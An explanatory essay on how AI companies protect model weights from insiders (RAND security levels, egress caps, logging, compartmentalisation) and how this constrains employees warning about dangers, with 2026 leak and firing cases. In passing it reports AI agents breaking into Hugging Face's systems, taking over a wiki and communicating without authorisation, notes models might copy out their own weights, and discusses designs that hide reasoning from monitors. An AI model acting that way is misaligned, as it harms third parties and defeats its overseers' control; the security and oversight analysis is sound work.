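# Model Weight Security and Employees' Freedom to Disclose Dangers

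## What AI companies keep secret and what a warning has to contain

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, keep much of their work secret, partly for commercial reasons and partly because some of what they hold, above all the models themselves, would be dangerous in other hands. So they limit what each employee can open or copy, log who does what on their systems, and have staff sign nondisclosure agreements.

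The same employees are often the first to see that a model is dangerous, because most outsiders get access to it only after its release. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, citing more than two dozen sources, that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely.

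A whistleblower is an employee who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines whistleblower protections as legal safeguards against retaliation for people, generally employees, who report misconduct, illegal activity, fraud or other wrongdoing in an organization. The report notes that the usual form of these laws fits AI badly, because a company that releases a model against its own safety policy may be taking a clear risk without breaking any law.

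The same employees are therefore expected both to protect secrets and to disclose dangers. The two conflict only when a warning has to contain something that a thief or a rival would also want, and how often that happens depends on what the secrets are.

### Model weights and why nobody can take them back

A modern AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers. During training, a program runs enormous amounts of text and other data through the model and repeatedly adjusts the numbers to improve its predictions. The final numbers are the model weights. RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organization that studied how to protect weights, wrote that those of leading models take up terabytes of storage. It also cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

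A thief who copies the finished weights pays none of that. According to RAND, the thief then needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, the structure the weights fit into. The computing power cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens at the time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights. A company that serves a model over the internet can screen requests, close the accounts of people who misuse it and fix faults as they are found. It can do none of this once someone is running a private copy, and that person can train the copy further until it stops refusing requests.

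The loss is also permanent, because stolen weights keep working and every holder can make more copies. A stolen password, by contrast, becomes useless once the company changes it. RAND counted one, arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing a Meta language model that spread online in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

### Tests for dangerous capabilities

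How much a theft matters depends on what the model can do. Before release, companies test for dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping with a biological weapon or a major cyberattack. The testers pick a kind of harm and write tasks that resemble steps towards it. They run the model on these tasks, often with its refusals switched off, because a refusal doesn't show that the model lacks the ability. Then they compare its score with a threshold, such as a human expert's score. Reaching the threshold means that the model has the dangerous capability.

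The company largely decides what follows a pass. Several companies have published policies that, according to RAND, match a model's capabilities and risks to a set of safety requirements. Fortune (2025) reported that when Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the model's test results led the company to apply stricter safety protocols than it had for any earlier model. Anthropic published many of the details in a 120-page safety report, known as a system card.

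Bommasani and colleagues call such tests early indicators of how a model may affect society, and caution that readers may mistake them for assurances of safety. A missing result therefore does more harm than leaving readers uninformed, because a reader who sees nine reassuring results and does not know of a tenth is more confident in the model's safety than one who saw no results.

### Six classes of sensitive information

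A confidentiality agreement can cover everything about a company that is not public, from the model weights to a remark in a meeting. That category is far too broad for judging a warning. The material falls into six classes, which differ in the harm a leak would do and in how much a warning depends on them.

| Class | What a leak does | How often a warning needs it |
|---|---|---|
| **Weights**: the trained model itself | Lets anyone run the model without safeguards, permanently | Almost never |
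| **Algorithmic secrets**: unpublished methods of design and training | Helps rivals and hostile states build an equal model | Sometimes; this is the hard case |
| **Security details**: access rules, monitoring, known weaknesses | Helps a thief reach the weights | Rarely, unless the warning is about weak security |
| **Hazardous technical content**: test questions and model answers that could help an attacker | Spreads the dangerous knowledge itself | Rarely in public; sometimes for an expert who checks the claim |
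| **Safety evidence**: test results, incident logs | Embarrasses the company; may reveal which model is worth stealing | Often |
| **Facts about decisions**: who knew, what the company withheld | Exposes the company and named colleagues to blame or lawsuits | Nearly always, if the warning alleges concealment |

Nobody has counted how often real warnings draw on each class, so the last column is based on judgement and a handful of public cases.

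The first row is the most certain. A reader could learn nothing about what a company tested, learned or concealed from the weights, which are terabytes of numbers. A sceptic who wanted to repeat a test would have to query the model but would not need a copy of it. RAND similarly observes that most ordinary uses of the weights inside the companies do not require the freedom to read them in full. A warning might need the weights in unusual cases, such as a dispute over whether the model a company tested is the one it later released, but even then an inspection on the company's premises would probably be enough.

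A warning consists mostly of safety evidence and facts about decisions, as the AI incidents of 2026 illustrate. In July a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI disclosed this only after Hugging Face had announced the breach, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch 2026), a commentary by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, who are all critics of OpenAI. Representative Greg Casar then pressed Anthropic about its own test environments. In a follow-up letter, he noted that an OpenAI team had observed unauthorized communication by the models as early as late May, but that nobody had escalated it. He asked whether anyone at Anthropic or the security firm Irregular had seen anomalous activity before July 23, whether network logs existed, and who was responsible for reviewing them. The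 logs are safety evidence, while the facts about decisions include who saw the activity, when they saw it, and who should have been looking. An employee could have answered all these questions without disclosing model weights or training methods.

An employee may also be the only source of the answers. In a separate incident, OpenAI's agents took over a German-language wiki. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Fortune (2026) afterward that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not have covered such events.

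Security details and hazardous content fall between these extremes. An employee who thinks a company guards its weights badly has to say something about its security, but can warn that too many people can copy the model without explaining how to copy it. Hazardous content raises the problem of information hazards, meaning true information that does harm by becoming known. Bommasani and colleagues argue that companies can publish general details about a model's risks without undermining security, especially when other models have already shown the same risks. For specific vulnerabilities, they recommend care and advance notice to whoever can fix them.

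### When the danger is in the method

Algorithmic secrets are a harder case, because sometimes the secret is what worries the employee. Much of the oversight of current models depends on reading the reasoning they write before they answer. A design that moves more of the reasoning inside the model, where nobody can read it, may be both a valuable trade secret and a safety problem. In September 2026 Senator Richard Blumenthal questioned OpenAI about one such feature, "recurrent depth", in which a model passes its internal state through the same layers several times before it writes anything. Blumenthal feared that OpenAI's changes would make it harder to detect abuse and to repeat the same kind of investigation.

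Suppose an employee had wanted to raise this before any outsider knew of it. Saying "the next model will be harder to monitor" would reveal little, but it would also give a listener little to check. Adding that the model does more of its reasoning internally would let an expert understand the claim and give competitors a hint. Naming the technique and how much it improved performance would tell them that an expensive experiment worked. At some point the added detail makes the warning useful to a rival, possibly before there is enough to convince a regulator.

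RAND, which grades companies' defences on five security levels, considers a model's architecture harder to protect than its weights, because many more people need to know it and because it is small enough to leave "in the mind of an engineer". Limiting how much data can leave a building doesn't prevent that. To stop such leaks, a company has to monitor whom its employees talk to and what they say, and employees pass on warnings through the same kinds of conversations.

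Bommasani and colleagues observe that a company loses little when the public learns what its competitors already know, and that sensitive commercial information can go to a government at little risk if the government has good information security. The hard case that remains is a concern nobody can understand without learning about methods that rivals do not know. Bommasani and colleagues also argue that the AI industry could improve transparency at this stage without immediately compromising security or trade secrets. This seems right for test results and decisions. It is less convincing when a new training method is itself the danger, because the details that support the warning also help others copy the method.

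### The omitted biological result

In a hypothetical case, an employee of an AI company finds that an unreleased model passed a test for dangerous biological capability. The company has since sent the government a report on the model's risks that does not include the result.

The employee's knowledge spreads over all six classes:

- The model itself is a matter of **weights**.
- The change in training that came just before the jump in the score is an **algorithmic secret**.
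- The name of the restricted system that holds the results, and the list of people who can open it, are **security details**.
- The test questions and the model's answers are **hazardous technical content**.
- The score, the threshold, the date and the version of the model are **safety evidence**.
- The draft report that included the result, the final one that did not, and the messages in between are **facts about decisions**.

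The warning can be given in one sentence: the model passed the test on a certain date, the company knew, and its report to the government omits the result. This draws only on safety evidence and facts about decisions. It is not quite harmless, since a thief could learn from it which weights are worth stealing, but it contains no biology or engineering.

An employee can explain a danger without revealing much, but may have to reveal a good deal more to be believed if the company firmly denies it. Most of the sensitive material is needed to answer such a denial. If the company says the test was faulty, somebody has to examine the questions and the model's answers. If it says further training removed the ability, somebody has to look at the training method. If it says the report concerned a different version of the model, the company's records can settle the matter fairly easily.

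### The letter of June 2024

The conflict became public after Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, even though he risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. On June 4, 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the thirteen were current or former OpenAI employees, and two came from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

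The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems that the public does not, and have only weak duties to share it with governments and none to share it with civil society. Employees could fill the gap, but confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking to anyone except the companies that might be failing to act. They asked companies to accept four principles:

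1. The company makes and enforces no agreement that forbids criticism of it over risks, and does not punish such criticism by holding back vested economic benefits.
2. The company provides a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to bring concerns about risk to its board, to regulators and to an independent organization with relevant expertise.
3. The company supports open criticism and lets these people raise concerns with the public too, so long as they appropriately protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
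4. The company does not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

In the fourth principle, the signatories conceded that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily, and that once an adequate anonymous process existed, employees should try it first. Until then, they wrote, employees should remain free to go to the public.

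In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, William Saunders, one of the signatories, later distinguished trade secrets, which another organization could use to replicate a company's systems, from the much larger body of information that is merely not public. On his reading, the third principle covers confidential information except trade secrets, while the fourth covers all confidential information related to a concern. In the invented case, the third principle would let the employee tell the public that a result is missing from the report, but not reveal the training method. The employee might reveal the method under the fourth, but only as far as the concern required. In Saunders's example of an acceptable use of the fourth principle, an employee reports through the anonymous channel, hears nothing within the 30 days in which the company promised to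 respond, and then speaks to a reporter while keeping confidential details to a minimum.

Saunders concedes that these are principles rather than laws and are not fully precise. Two gaps affect what an employee may disclose: the letter leaves open who decides that a process has failed, and it has no rule for hazardous technical content. A set of questions about pathogens may have no commercial value and still be too dangerous to publish, so a rule that protects only trade secrets would not protect the public from its release.

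OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was needed, and pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee led by board members and safety leaders, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*. As described, neither channel reached a regulator or an independent organization, as the second principle would require. In January 2026 the company published a revised policy on raising concerns, which it says protects employees' rights to raise issues about AI safety, the law or company policies (OpenAI, 2026).

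Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* made a different complaint, that the signatories had offered hardly any specifics. Kokotajlo's one concrete allegation in the *New York Times* was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time. Platformer acknowledged that the signatories' agreements with OpenAI might explain why the charges felt so thin. The allegation lacked a test record or a document showing who had approved the release, and the agreements kept that kind of material confidential.

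## How companies guard model weights against their own staff

Companies use insider controls to stop employees from copying model weights. These are technical barriers and personnel rules that limit what people with legitimate access can do. A confidentiality agreement only lets a company punish an employee who takes something. Some insider controls apply only to the weights, but those that also cover documents and conversations can make it harder for employees to warn others about dangers.

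### What insiders have allegedly taken

*FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026) covers the best-known recent case. According to the article, an OpenAI team that searches the offices for bugs found a recording device on September 30, 2026, in a conference room where executives discussed confidential research and plans. The device was in a USB port behind a television, under a small piece of toilet paper. OpenAI called the FBI, which arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen and engineering lead at the company, on October 9.

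The FBI alleges that in late September Alfozan used his spouse's account to ask a chatbot about building and installing a recorder and encrypting the audio. It alleges that he also used a workplace tool to find out where executives met. According to the FBI, cameras filmed him on October 5 looking behind the television for the device, which was no longer there, and a bag he left in another room held a similar one. He is charged with secretly recording conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

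The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports that Magistrate Judge Alex Tse first ordered Alfozan detained, then on November 24 granted him release on a $1 million bond, citing insufficient evidence that he spied for the Saudi government. His lawyer had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that prosecutors replied that the defence wrongly assumed their investigation was complete. The next day they asked the court to revoke his release because of his ties to Saudi Arabia, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* gave the hearing date as December 3. Alfozan has not been convicted.

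In an earlier case, a federal grand jury indicted Linwei Ding in March 2024 on four counts of stealing AI-related trade secrets from Google. According to the Justice Department, he moved confidential files from the company's network to a personal account while secretly affiliated with AI companies in China.

The alleged targets were conversations in one case and files in the other. Two cases can't show what insiders usually want, and undetected thefts don't appear in court records. Still, the cases suggest that a company worried about its staff has to protect more than the weights.

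The experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. RAND also describes how a foreign agent might recruit an employee without admitting to working for a government. The agent can tailor a story to what the employee already believes, for example by pretending to want more transparency when talking to someone who thinks the company is too secretive. An employee with a sincere safety concern is therefore a plausible target for a spy, and a security team can't treat good motives as proof that a leak is harmless. Employees also have a reason to prefer disclosing concerns to someone whose identity they can check.

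### Five levels of security

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report, grades a company's defences by the attackers they could probably stop. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, two of them specialists in insider threats, and lists minimum measures for each security level (SL). Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | What it asks about insiders |
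|---|---|---|
| **SL1** | Amateurs | Give each account only the permissions it needs; keep an access log |
| **SL2** | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Keep weights on servers only and log sensitive interactions; the threat model leaves insiders out |
| **SL3** | Criminal syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees | Harden access to the weights, require two approvals, screen staff, run an insider threat programme |
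| **SL4** | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Cap outgoing data in hardware, ban phones near the weights, test employees' integrity |
| **SL5** | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Isolate the weights completely, supervise everyone who enters, match the protection of top-secret material |

RAND's requirements cover insider threats only from SL3, although RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. A company could therefore meet every SL2 requirement and have little protection against its own engineers. The lists are rough benchmarks rather than a formal standard, and the experts agreed far more about SL1 and SL2 than about the top two levels. They disagreed most about measures that would seriously harm productivity, collaboration and culture.

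### Controls on the weights

The simplest control is to give fewer people access to the weights. For SL3, RAND suggests that at most 100 people may run their own code on the weights with limited output, at most 50 may work with them freely on an isolated network, and at most 20 may make copies. Some of the experts thought these limits too high and wanted the total in the low tens, while others considered such cuts unnecessary or unworkable. A short access list protects the weights from most of the staff and from a hacker who has stolen the login of somebody not on the list.

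Restricting staff access to model weights barely hinders someone who wants to report a danger, because they almost never need the weights to give a warning. It does hinder them slightly in an indirect way, because fewer people can rerun a disputed test on the same version of the model.

If two people must approve each action, an employee who is still on the access list needs an accomplice to steal the weights. At SL3, at least two people have to approve any change to sensitive code, and several people, including a senior executive, have to approve making a full copy of the weights. SL4 adds a delay, for example 24 hours, so that colleagues have time to notice and block a malicious change. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the highest level, requires one of the two approvers for any operation on the weights to hold the company's highest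 internal clearance.

A rule that requires a second person's approval only for operations on weights has no effect on warnings. If a company extended the rule to documents that leave the building, the second approver could veto a complaint.

Hardened interfaces limit what people can do with the weights once they have access. RAND describes three kinds, any of which would do for SL3:

- Staff use a few functions that the security team has checked, such as one that takes in text and returns the model's answer.
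- Staff run any code they like, but on a machine that lets out only a small amount of data.
- Staff work without restrictions in a room that has no network connection and that no storage device may enter or leave.

Safe functions are hard to choose, because even a function that returns only one weight at a time could let somebody extract all the weights by calling it repeatedly.

These interfaces make it harder to find dangers, though not to report them. Many existing tools for debugging and interpretability research, which studies how a model works internally, need full access to the weights, and RAND notes that they satisfy none of the three options. Thiergart and colleagues go further and prohibit interactive coding in the area that holds the weights, where only code that staff have tested and signed in advance may run. A researcher who notices something odd in a model could no longer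 investigate it immediately.

### Why a data cap stops a copy but not a memo

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a protected system in a given time. It works because the weights of a leading model are very large.

The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, fill 2 terabytes. If the system lets out at most 10 gigabytes a day, a complete copy would take 200 days to leave. The same limit would let out 5,000 memos of 2 megabytes each every day.

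The 200-day estimate is too optimistic. A thief may not need the weights at full precision, and RAND advises companies to assume that 4 bits per weight would be enough. That is a quarter of two bytes, so the time falls to 50 days. In models that use only part of their network for each word, even a fraction of the weights might carry dangerous capabilities. To allow for this and for tricks nobody has found yet, RAND recommends treating the weights as at most a tenth of their real size. That would cut the time to 20 days.

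A company might well fail to notice a slow leak for 20 days, so a cap of 10 gigabytes is too loose to rely on alone. RAND's example caps are far tighter, at 1 percent of the weights' size per year for the SL3 option with limited output and 5 percent per year across all outside connections for SL4.

| Cap for a 2-terabyte model | Allowance per day | Full copy takes | A tenth takes | Share of a day used by a 2-megabyte memo |
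|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabytes a day | 10 gigabytes | 200 days | 20 days | 0.02% |
| 5% of the weights a year | 274 megabytes | 20 years | 2 years | 0.7% |
| 1% of the weights a year | 55 megabytes | 100 years | 10 years | 4% |

Even the tightest of these caps leaves room for about 27 memos a day. Most memos wouldn't count toward the cap, because it applies to the machines that hold the weights and people write memos on their laptops. The cap matters more for raw evidence from inside the protected system, but that is small too. The transcript of a biological test with 1,000 questions would be 4 megabytes if each question and its answer took up 4 kilobytes. Companies can therefore protect weights very strictly without blocking warnings.

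The experts disagreed sharply about data caps, with some calling them incredibly useful and cheap, and others ineffective and very damaging to legitimate work. RAND's figures show how hard it is to satisfy both sides. Its example of a workable quota, 1 gigabyte a month for each of 50 researchers, adds up to 600 gigabytes a year, which is 30 percent of a 2-terabyte model rather than 1 percent.

The defence also depends on dangerous models being large. A model with 20 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, takes up 10 gigabytes, which someone could copy out in a day under the loosest cap in the table. RAND accepts that the approach may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous.

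Size does not protect algorithmic secrets in the same way. A page describing a new training method takes up a few kilobytes, and a cap low enough to stop it would also stop ordinary email. A company has to protect its methods by controlling people and documents instead.

### Controls on people and documents

Compartmentalisation limits each employee's access to the information their work requires. This restricts how much any one person can give away, whether in a file or in conversation, so it is one of the few controls that work for algorithmic secrets. It can also keep staff from seeing a danger.

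Suppose the company in the invented case had divided the work more strictly. The team that ran the biological test would know the score but never see the report to the government, and the staff who wrote the report would work from a summary without seeing the score. Both groups could do their jobs honestly and not notice the omission, because noticing it requires seeing both the score and the report. The only people who had seen both might be the managers who decided to leave the result out.

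Compartmentalisation can leave every employee knowing too little to give a warning. Even good whistleblower laws and hotlines don't help then, because they assume that an employee knows there is something to report. Compartmentalisation is therefore probably the insider control that harms safety the most, even though it involves no punishment and no blocking of messages.

A company could avoid much of this drawback by setting separate access rules for methods and for safety evidence. It could let the people who run a test read the final report's account of that test. They already know the result, so they would learn almost nothing a rival could use, and they would notice if the report left it out.

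Information about the security measures can itself be restricted. At SL4, RAND recommends that a company treat important details of how it protects its weights as sensitive and not discuss them outside secure locations. This is reasonable because a thief would want those details, but it would also make it harder for an employee who believes the weights are badly protected to discuss the problem with colleagues or explain it to an outsider.

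Logs record who opened or changed what. At SL2, companies log all sensitive interactions. At SL3, they also use software to look for unusual patterns and have people check samples by hand. SL4 includes monitoring systems that most employees cannot see. Logs don't physically stop a theft, but they help investigators afterwards. They also deter theft, which is why RAND recommends telling staff that the company monitors their use of the weights.

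Logs of access to documents affect employees' willingness to give warnings much more than logs of access to weights do. If a newspaper reveals that a company omitted a test result from a report, the company can list everyone who opened both the result and the report. An employee who knows that this list may have only five names may decide to say nothing.

But the same records can help an honest employee. If the company denies that an earlier draft included the result, a log can show when the passage was removed and who removed it. For SL4, RAND wants hardware that prevents anyone from editing the monitoring logs. This is meant to stop intruders from hiding what they did, but it would also stop a manager from doing so, provided that the log covers documents and an investigator can obtain it.

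Behavioural monitoring goes beyond computer records. Thiergart and colleagues build on guidance from NIST, the US standards agency. NIST recommends that insider threat programmes use personnel files because some insider crimes follow "ongoing patterns of disgruntled behavior and conflicts with coworkers". RAND cites a Defense Department finding that people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40 percent of cases in which employees were convicted of taking data.

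An employee who keeps objecting to a decision about a dangerous model might also look disgruntled and get into conflicts. The 40 percent figure is the share of thieves who had seemed troubled, and it doesn't measure how often troubled employees are thieves. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a company of 5,000 people has two thieves, and that 40 percent of thieves and 5 percent of everyone else seem disgruntled. About 250 employees would seem disgruntled, and on average fewer than one of them would be a thief. Almost everyone the company looked at more closely would be innocent, and some of them would be the people most worried about safety.

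Under the draft SL5 standard, a company may suspend an employee's access when signs of risk emerge. This makes sense for a suspected thief, but it would also cut off an employee with a safety concern from the test records that support it. NIST's guidance recommends involving lawyers and privacy officials to keep monitoring within the law. A company could also rule that raising a safety concern never counts as a sign of risk. This would do little to weaken security as long as copying files and unusual access still counted.

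RAND accepts that employees sometimes need to report to outsiders. For SL4, it recommends telling employees how to report suspected illegitimate access to the weights, including to the FBI if a senior company official is involved. The reasoning is that employees can't rely on internal channels when their own leadership may be the problem. RAND is concerned only with theft, but the same reasoning applies just as well to a test result that the leadership left out of a report.

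Background checks are meant to catch applicants and employees whom a foreign intelligence service has planted, bribed or threatened. At SL3, companies check all employees and screen those with access to weights or other sensitive systems every six months. For people with direct access to the weights, SL4 calls for something comparable to the US Personnel Reliability Program, which covers staff who work with nuclear weapons. Background checks do not restrict documents or speech, and a check at hiring has little effect on later warnings. Repeated screening is riskier for an employee who criticizes the company, because it gives the company a regular opportunity to take away their access.

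Device rules keep phones, cameras and storage devices away from protected areas. At SL3, companies also search their premises for unauthorized devices, for example once a month. A search of this kind turned up the recorder at OpenAI. Under these rules, an employee can't photograph a test result or record the meeting in which managers decide to withhold it. If the company later disputes the employee's account, the employee may have no evidence to support it.

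RAND acknowledges that its isolated room relies on how little people can carry out in their heads or on paper. No one can memorize two terabytes of numbers, but that employee can still remember the name of the test, the score, the date and where the company keeps the record. With those details, an outside inspector could find the document without anyone smuggling out a copy.

### Where the companies stand and what SL5 would add

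*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, puts the leading AI companies at roughly SL3, which should stop criminal groups and insiders but not well-resourced states. It also describes lapses, including one in April 2026 in which an unauthorized group reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access given to a contractor. Using a model is not the same as copying its weights, but the incident shows that a company's insiders include contractors as well as employees.

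The recording case shows some of OpenAI's practice. The company had cameras in the office, a team to search for bugs, and the means to cut off an employee's access. It said that after finding the device and before dismissing Alfozan, it suspended his network access, took back his equipment and closed parts of the office to him. Yet he allegedly got into the same conference room again on October 5, which Forlini called a continued breakdown in security. An overall grade such as SL3 can hide the difference between having a control and having one that works.

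As far as is publicly known, nobody has reached SL5. RAND wrote in 2024 that it was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. In the draft standard of March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues want AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. They imagine an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. They thank OpenAI's chief information security officer (CISO) and Anthropic's deputy CISO, among others, though this doesn't imply endorsement. According to MATS, a research training programme, the team is now building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with leading AI companies. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme with the same goal and lists personnel security among its five main needs.

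The draft puts the weights in sealed areas with a physical limit on outgoing data, inside a larger network that has no connection to the outside. The design is partly a defence against AI models, which might try to copy their own weights out, so people worried about dangerous AI also have reason to support it.

The larger network would make it harder for an employee to share evidence of a danger. It would hold much of the company's research as well as its weights, because Thiergart and colleagues also want to protect research and software that could help an adversary build a comparable model. It might well also hold test results and internal discussions about a dangerous capability, which an employee could then no longer attach to an email, however small the file. An egress limit doesn't hinder warnings when the weights are on one set of machines and the documents are on another, but the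 larger network would largely remove that separation.

The draft bases its building rules on those for rooms where governments handle secret intelligence, which have no windows, no wireless devices and walls that keep conversations from being overheard. Which of these rules apply depends on whether a company wants to prevent only the theft of weights and encryption keys, or also sabotage and the theft of algorithmic secrets. A company with the narrower aim could keep far more of its safety evidence outside such rooms.

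The draft also sorts staff into five sensitivity levels. People at the lowest level sign an ordinary confidentiality agreement, while the highest levels require interviews with references, intensive monitoring and restrictions that continue after employees leave the company. Only people at the top level may enter the protected areas without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. An employee who found a suppressed result there would have a witness, who might back up the story or report the employee to security.

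Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet people well enough to keep out a determined state's spies. One option they raise is to involve the government, for instance through classified contracts. Employees could then face government secrecy rules as well as the company's own.

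## How leak investigations fall on people who raise safety concerns

When confidential information leaks, the company usually tries to find the source by looking for employees who had access to the information and who talk to outsiders. Employees who work on safety often meet both criteria, so they can come under suspicion even when someone else was the source.

### From the leak to the sanction

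Suppose a newspaper reports that the company in the invented case left a test result out of its report to the government. The employee who noticed the omission never spoke to the newspaper, but a week before the story ran, the employee had asked a researcher at an outside safety group, in general terms, how seriously to take a missing result.

The investigation starts because the article contains something only insiders knew. The security team can't tell from the article whether the source was a worried colleague, a careless one or someone who also sells secrets. The team has good reason to assume the worst at first, because someone who passes on a test result may be able to pass on training methods too.

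Next, the team uses the access logs to list everyone who opened both the result and the report. The employee is on the list and may stand out for having opened several drafts of a report that someone else was writing. People compare drafts to confirm that something was left out, but an investigator may suspect the employee of collecting documents for a buyer.

The team then searches company email, chats and laptops, and may ask to see personal phones. If the employee wrote to the safety researcher on an encrypted messaging app, the investigators learn that the two talked outside company systems, and may also learn that the app deleted the messages after a set time. Spies use this setting to hide what they send, but employees who fear retaliation use it too, and many people use it out of habit. Once the messages are deleted, the employee can't show that they contained no secrets.

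An employee interviewed about contact with an outside researcher has no safe answer. Admitting the contact confirms part of the suspicion, while keeping quiet to protect the researcher looks like concealment. Refusing to unlock a phone looks much the same whether it holds family messages and medical appointments or stolen files.

The last step is the sanction. A prosecutor would have to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, but most American employers can dismiss someone for almost any reason the law doesn't forbid, including that managers no longer trust the employee. Employers may not need to find the newspaper's source, because searching an employee's messages can reveal a breach of a different rule.

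### Why most suspects are innocent

Like a search for disgruntled staff, a search for suspicious contacts mostly turns up innocent people. The suspicion can fall heavily on employees who talk to outside safety groups. In an invented example, a company has 3,000 staff, of whom 3 are spies and 60 regularly talk to such groups. The security team uses one warning sign, such as frequent private contact with people who study the company's models.

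| Group | People | Share showing the sign | Expected number showing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spies | 3 | 80% | 2.4 |
| Safety contacts | 60 | 50% | 30 |
| Everyone else | 2,937 | 1% | 29.4 |
| Total | 3,000 | | about 62 |

Most spies show the sign and few ordinary employees do, yet only about 1 in 26 of the people who show it is a spy. Nearly half of the suspects are safety contacts, who make up only 2 percent of the staff.

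A team would normally look for a second sign before acting, and the result depends heavily on which one it picks. Suppose it checks who uses disappearing messages, and that 80 percent of the remaining spies do, along with 60 percent of the safety contacts and 20 percent of the others. That leaves about 26 suspects, of whom 2 are spies and 18 are safety contacts. The safety contacts' share of suspects has risen from about half to 70 percent, because the second sign measures much the same thing as the first, a wish to talk to outsiders in private.

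Suppose instead that the team checks for large file transfers with no work purpose, and that half the spies make them but only 1 percent of everyone else does. On average, fewer than two suspects are left, and two-thirds of them are spies. But the check finds an average of only 1.2 of the 3 spies, and it would do little against the theft of algorithmic secrets.

These calculations treat the signs as independent within each group, and nobody has published real rates for an AI company. The general result holds for other figures as long as spies are much rarer than safety contacts and both groups often show the sign.

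A long list of innocent suspects does little harm if investigators next check file transfers discreetly, but much more if they search phones. Suppose 20 percent of employees have broken some rule on handling information in the past year. Searching the 30 safety contacts on the list would then turn up about six violations, none of them espionage. Searching 30 randomly chosen colleagues would turn up about as many, but those violations would remain undiscovered because investigators had no reason to search them.

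### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers followed much of this sequence. Tomek Korbak studied how well people can monitor AI models by reading the models' written reasoning. He was also the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the Hugging Face break-in. Mikita Balesni worked on the same investigation and on getting AI companies to agree to keep their models monitorable. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

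On September 1, 2026, the news site The Information published an article about OpenAI's new Astra model, whose design reportedly improved its performance while making its reasoning less visible to people. In the terms used above, the design was both an algorithmic secret and a safety concern. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and looked for its source, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which retells a *Wall Street Journal* account. That month, OpenAI's security team called three safety researchers into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of giving details of model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside AI safety researcher.

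Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that the company reportedly found that the three had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with Greenblatt, who then worked at Redwood Research. OpenAI had itself let researchers from Redwood and METR see internal records of the Hugging Face break-in, so contact with someone at Redwood was not suspicious in itself. The investigators' question had to be what the messages contained, which is hard to determine when messages disappear.

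Free Press Journal dates the dismissals to October 1 and places them weeks after the arrest of the engineer accused of bugging a conference room, but the FBI arrested him on October 9. OpenAI found the recording device on September 30, so the discovery is unlikely to have prompted phone checks that took place in September.

### What OpenAI and the researchers say

OpenAI called the matter a breach of trust and said a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company told NPR that the three researchers had broken policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside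 evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). It has not published which information or rules were involved.

According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Bloomberg reported that at least some of the allegedly leaked information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Infrastructure is different from model design, so even the subject of the alleged leak remains uncertain.

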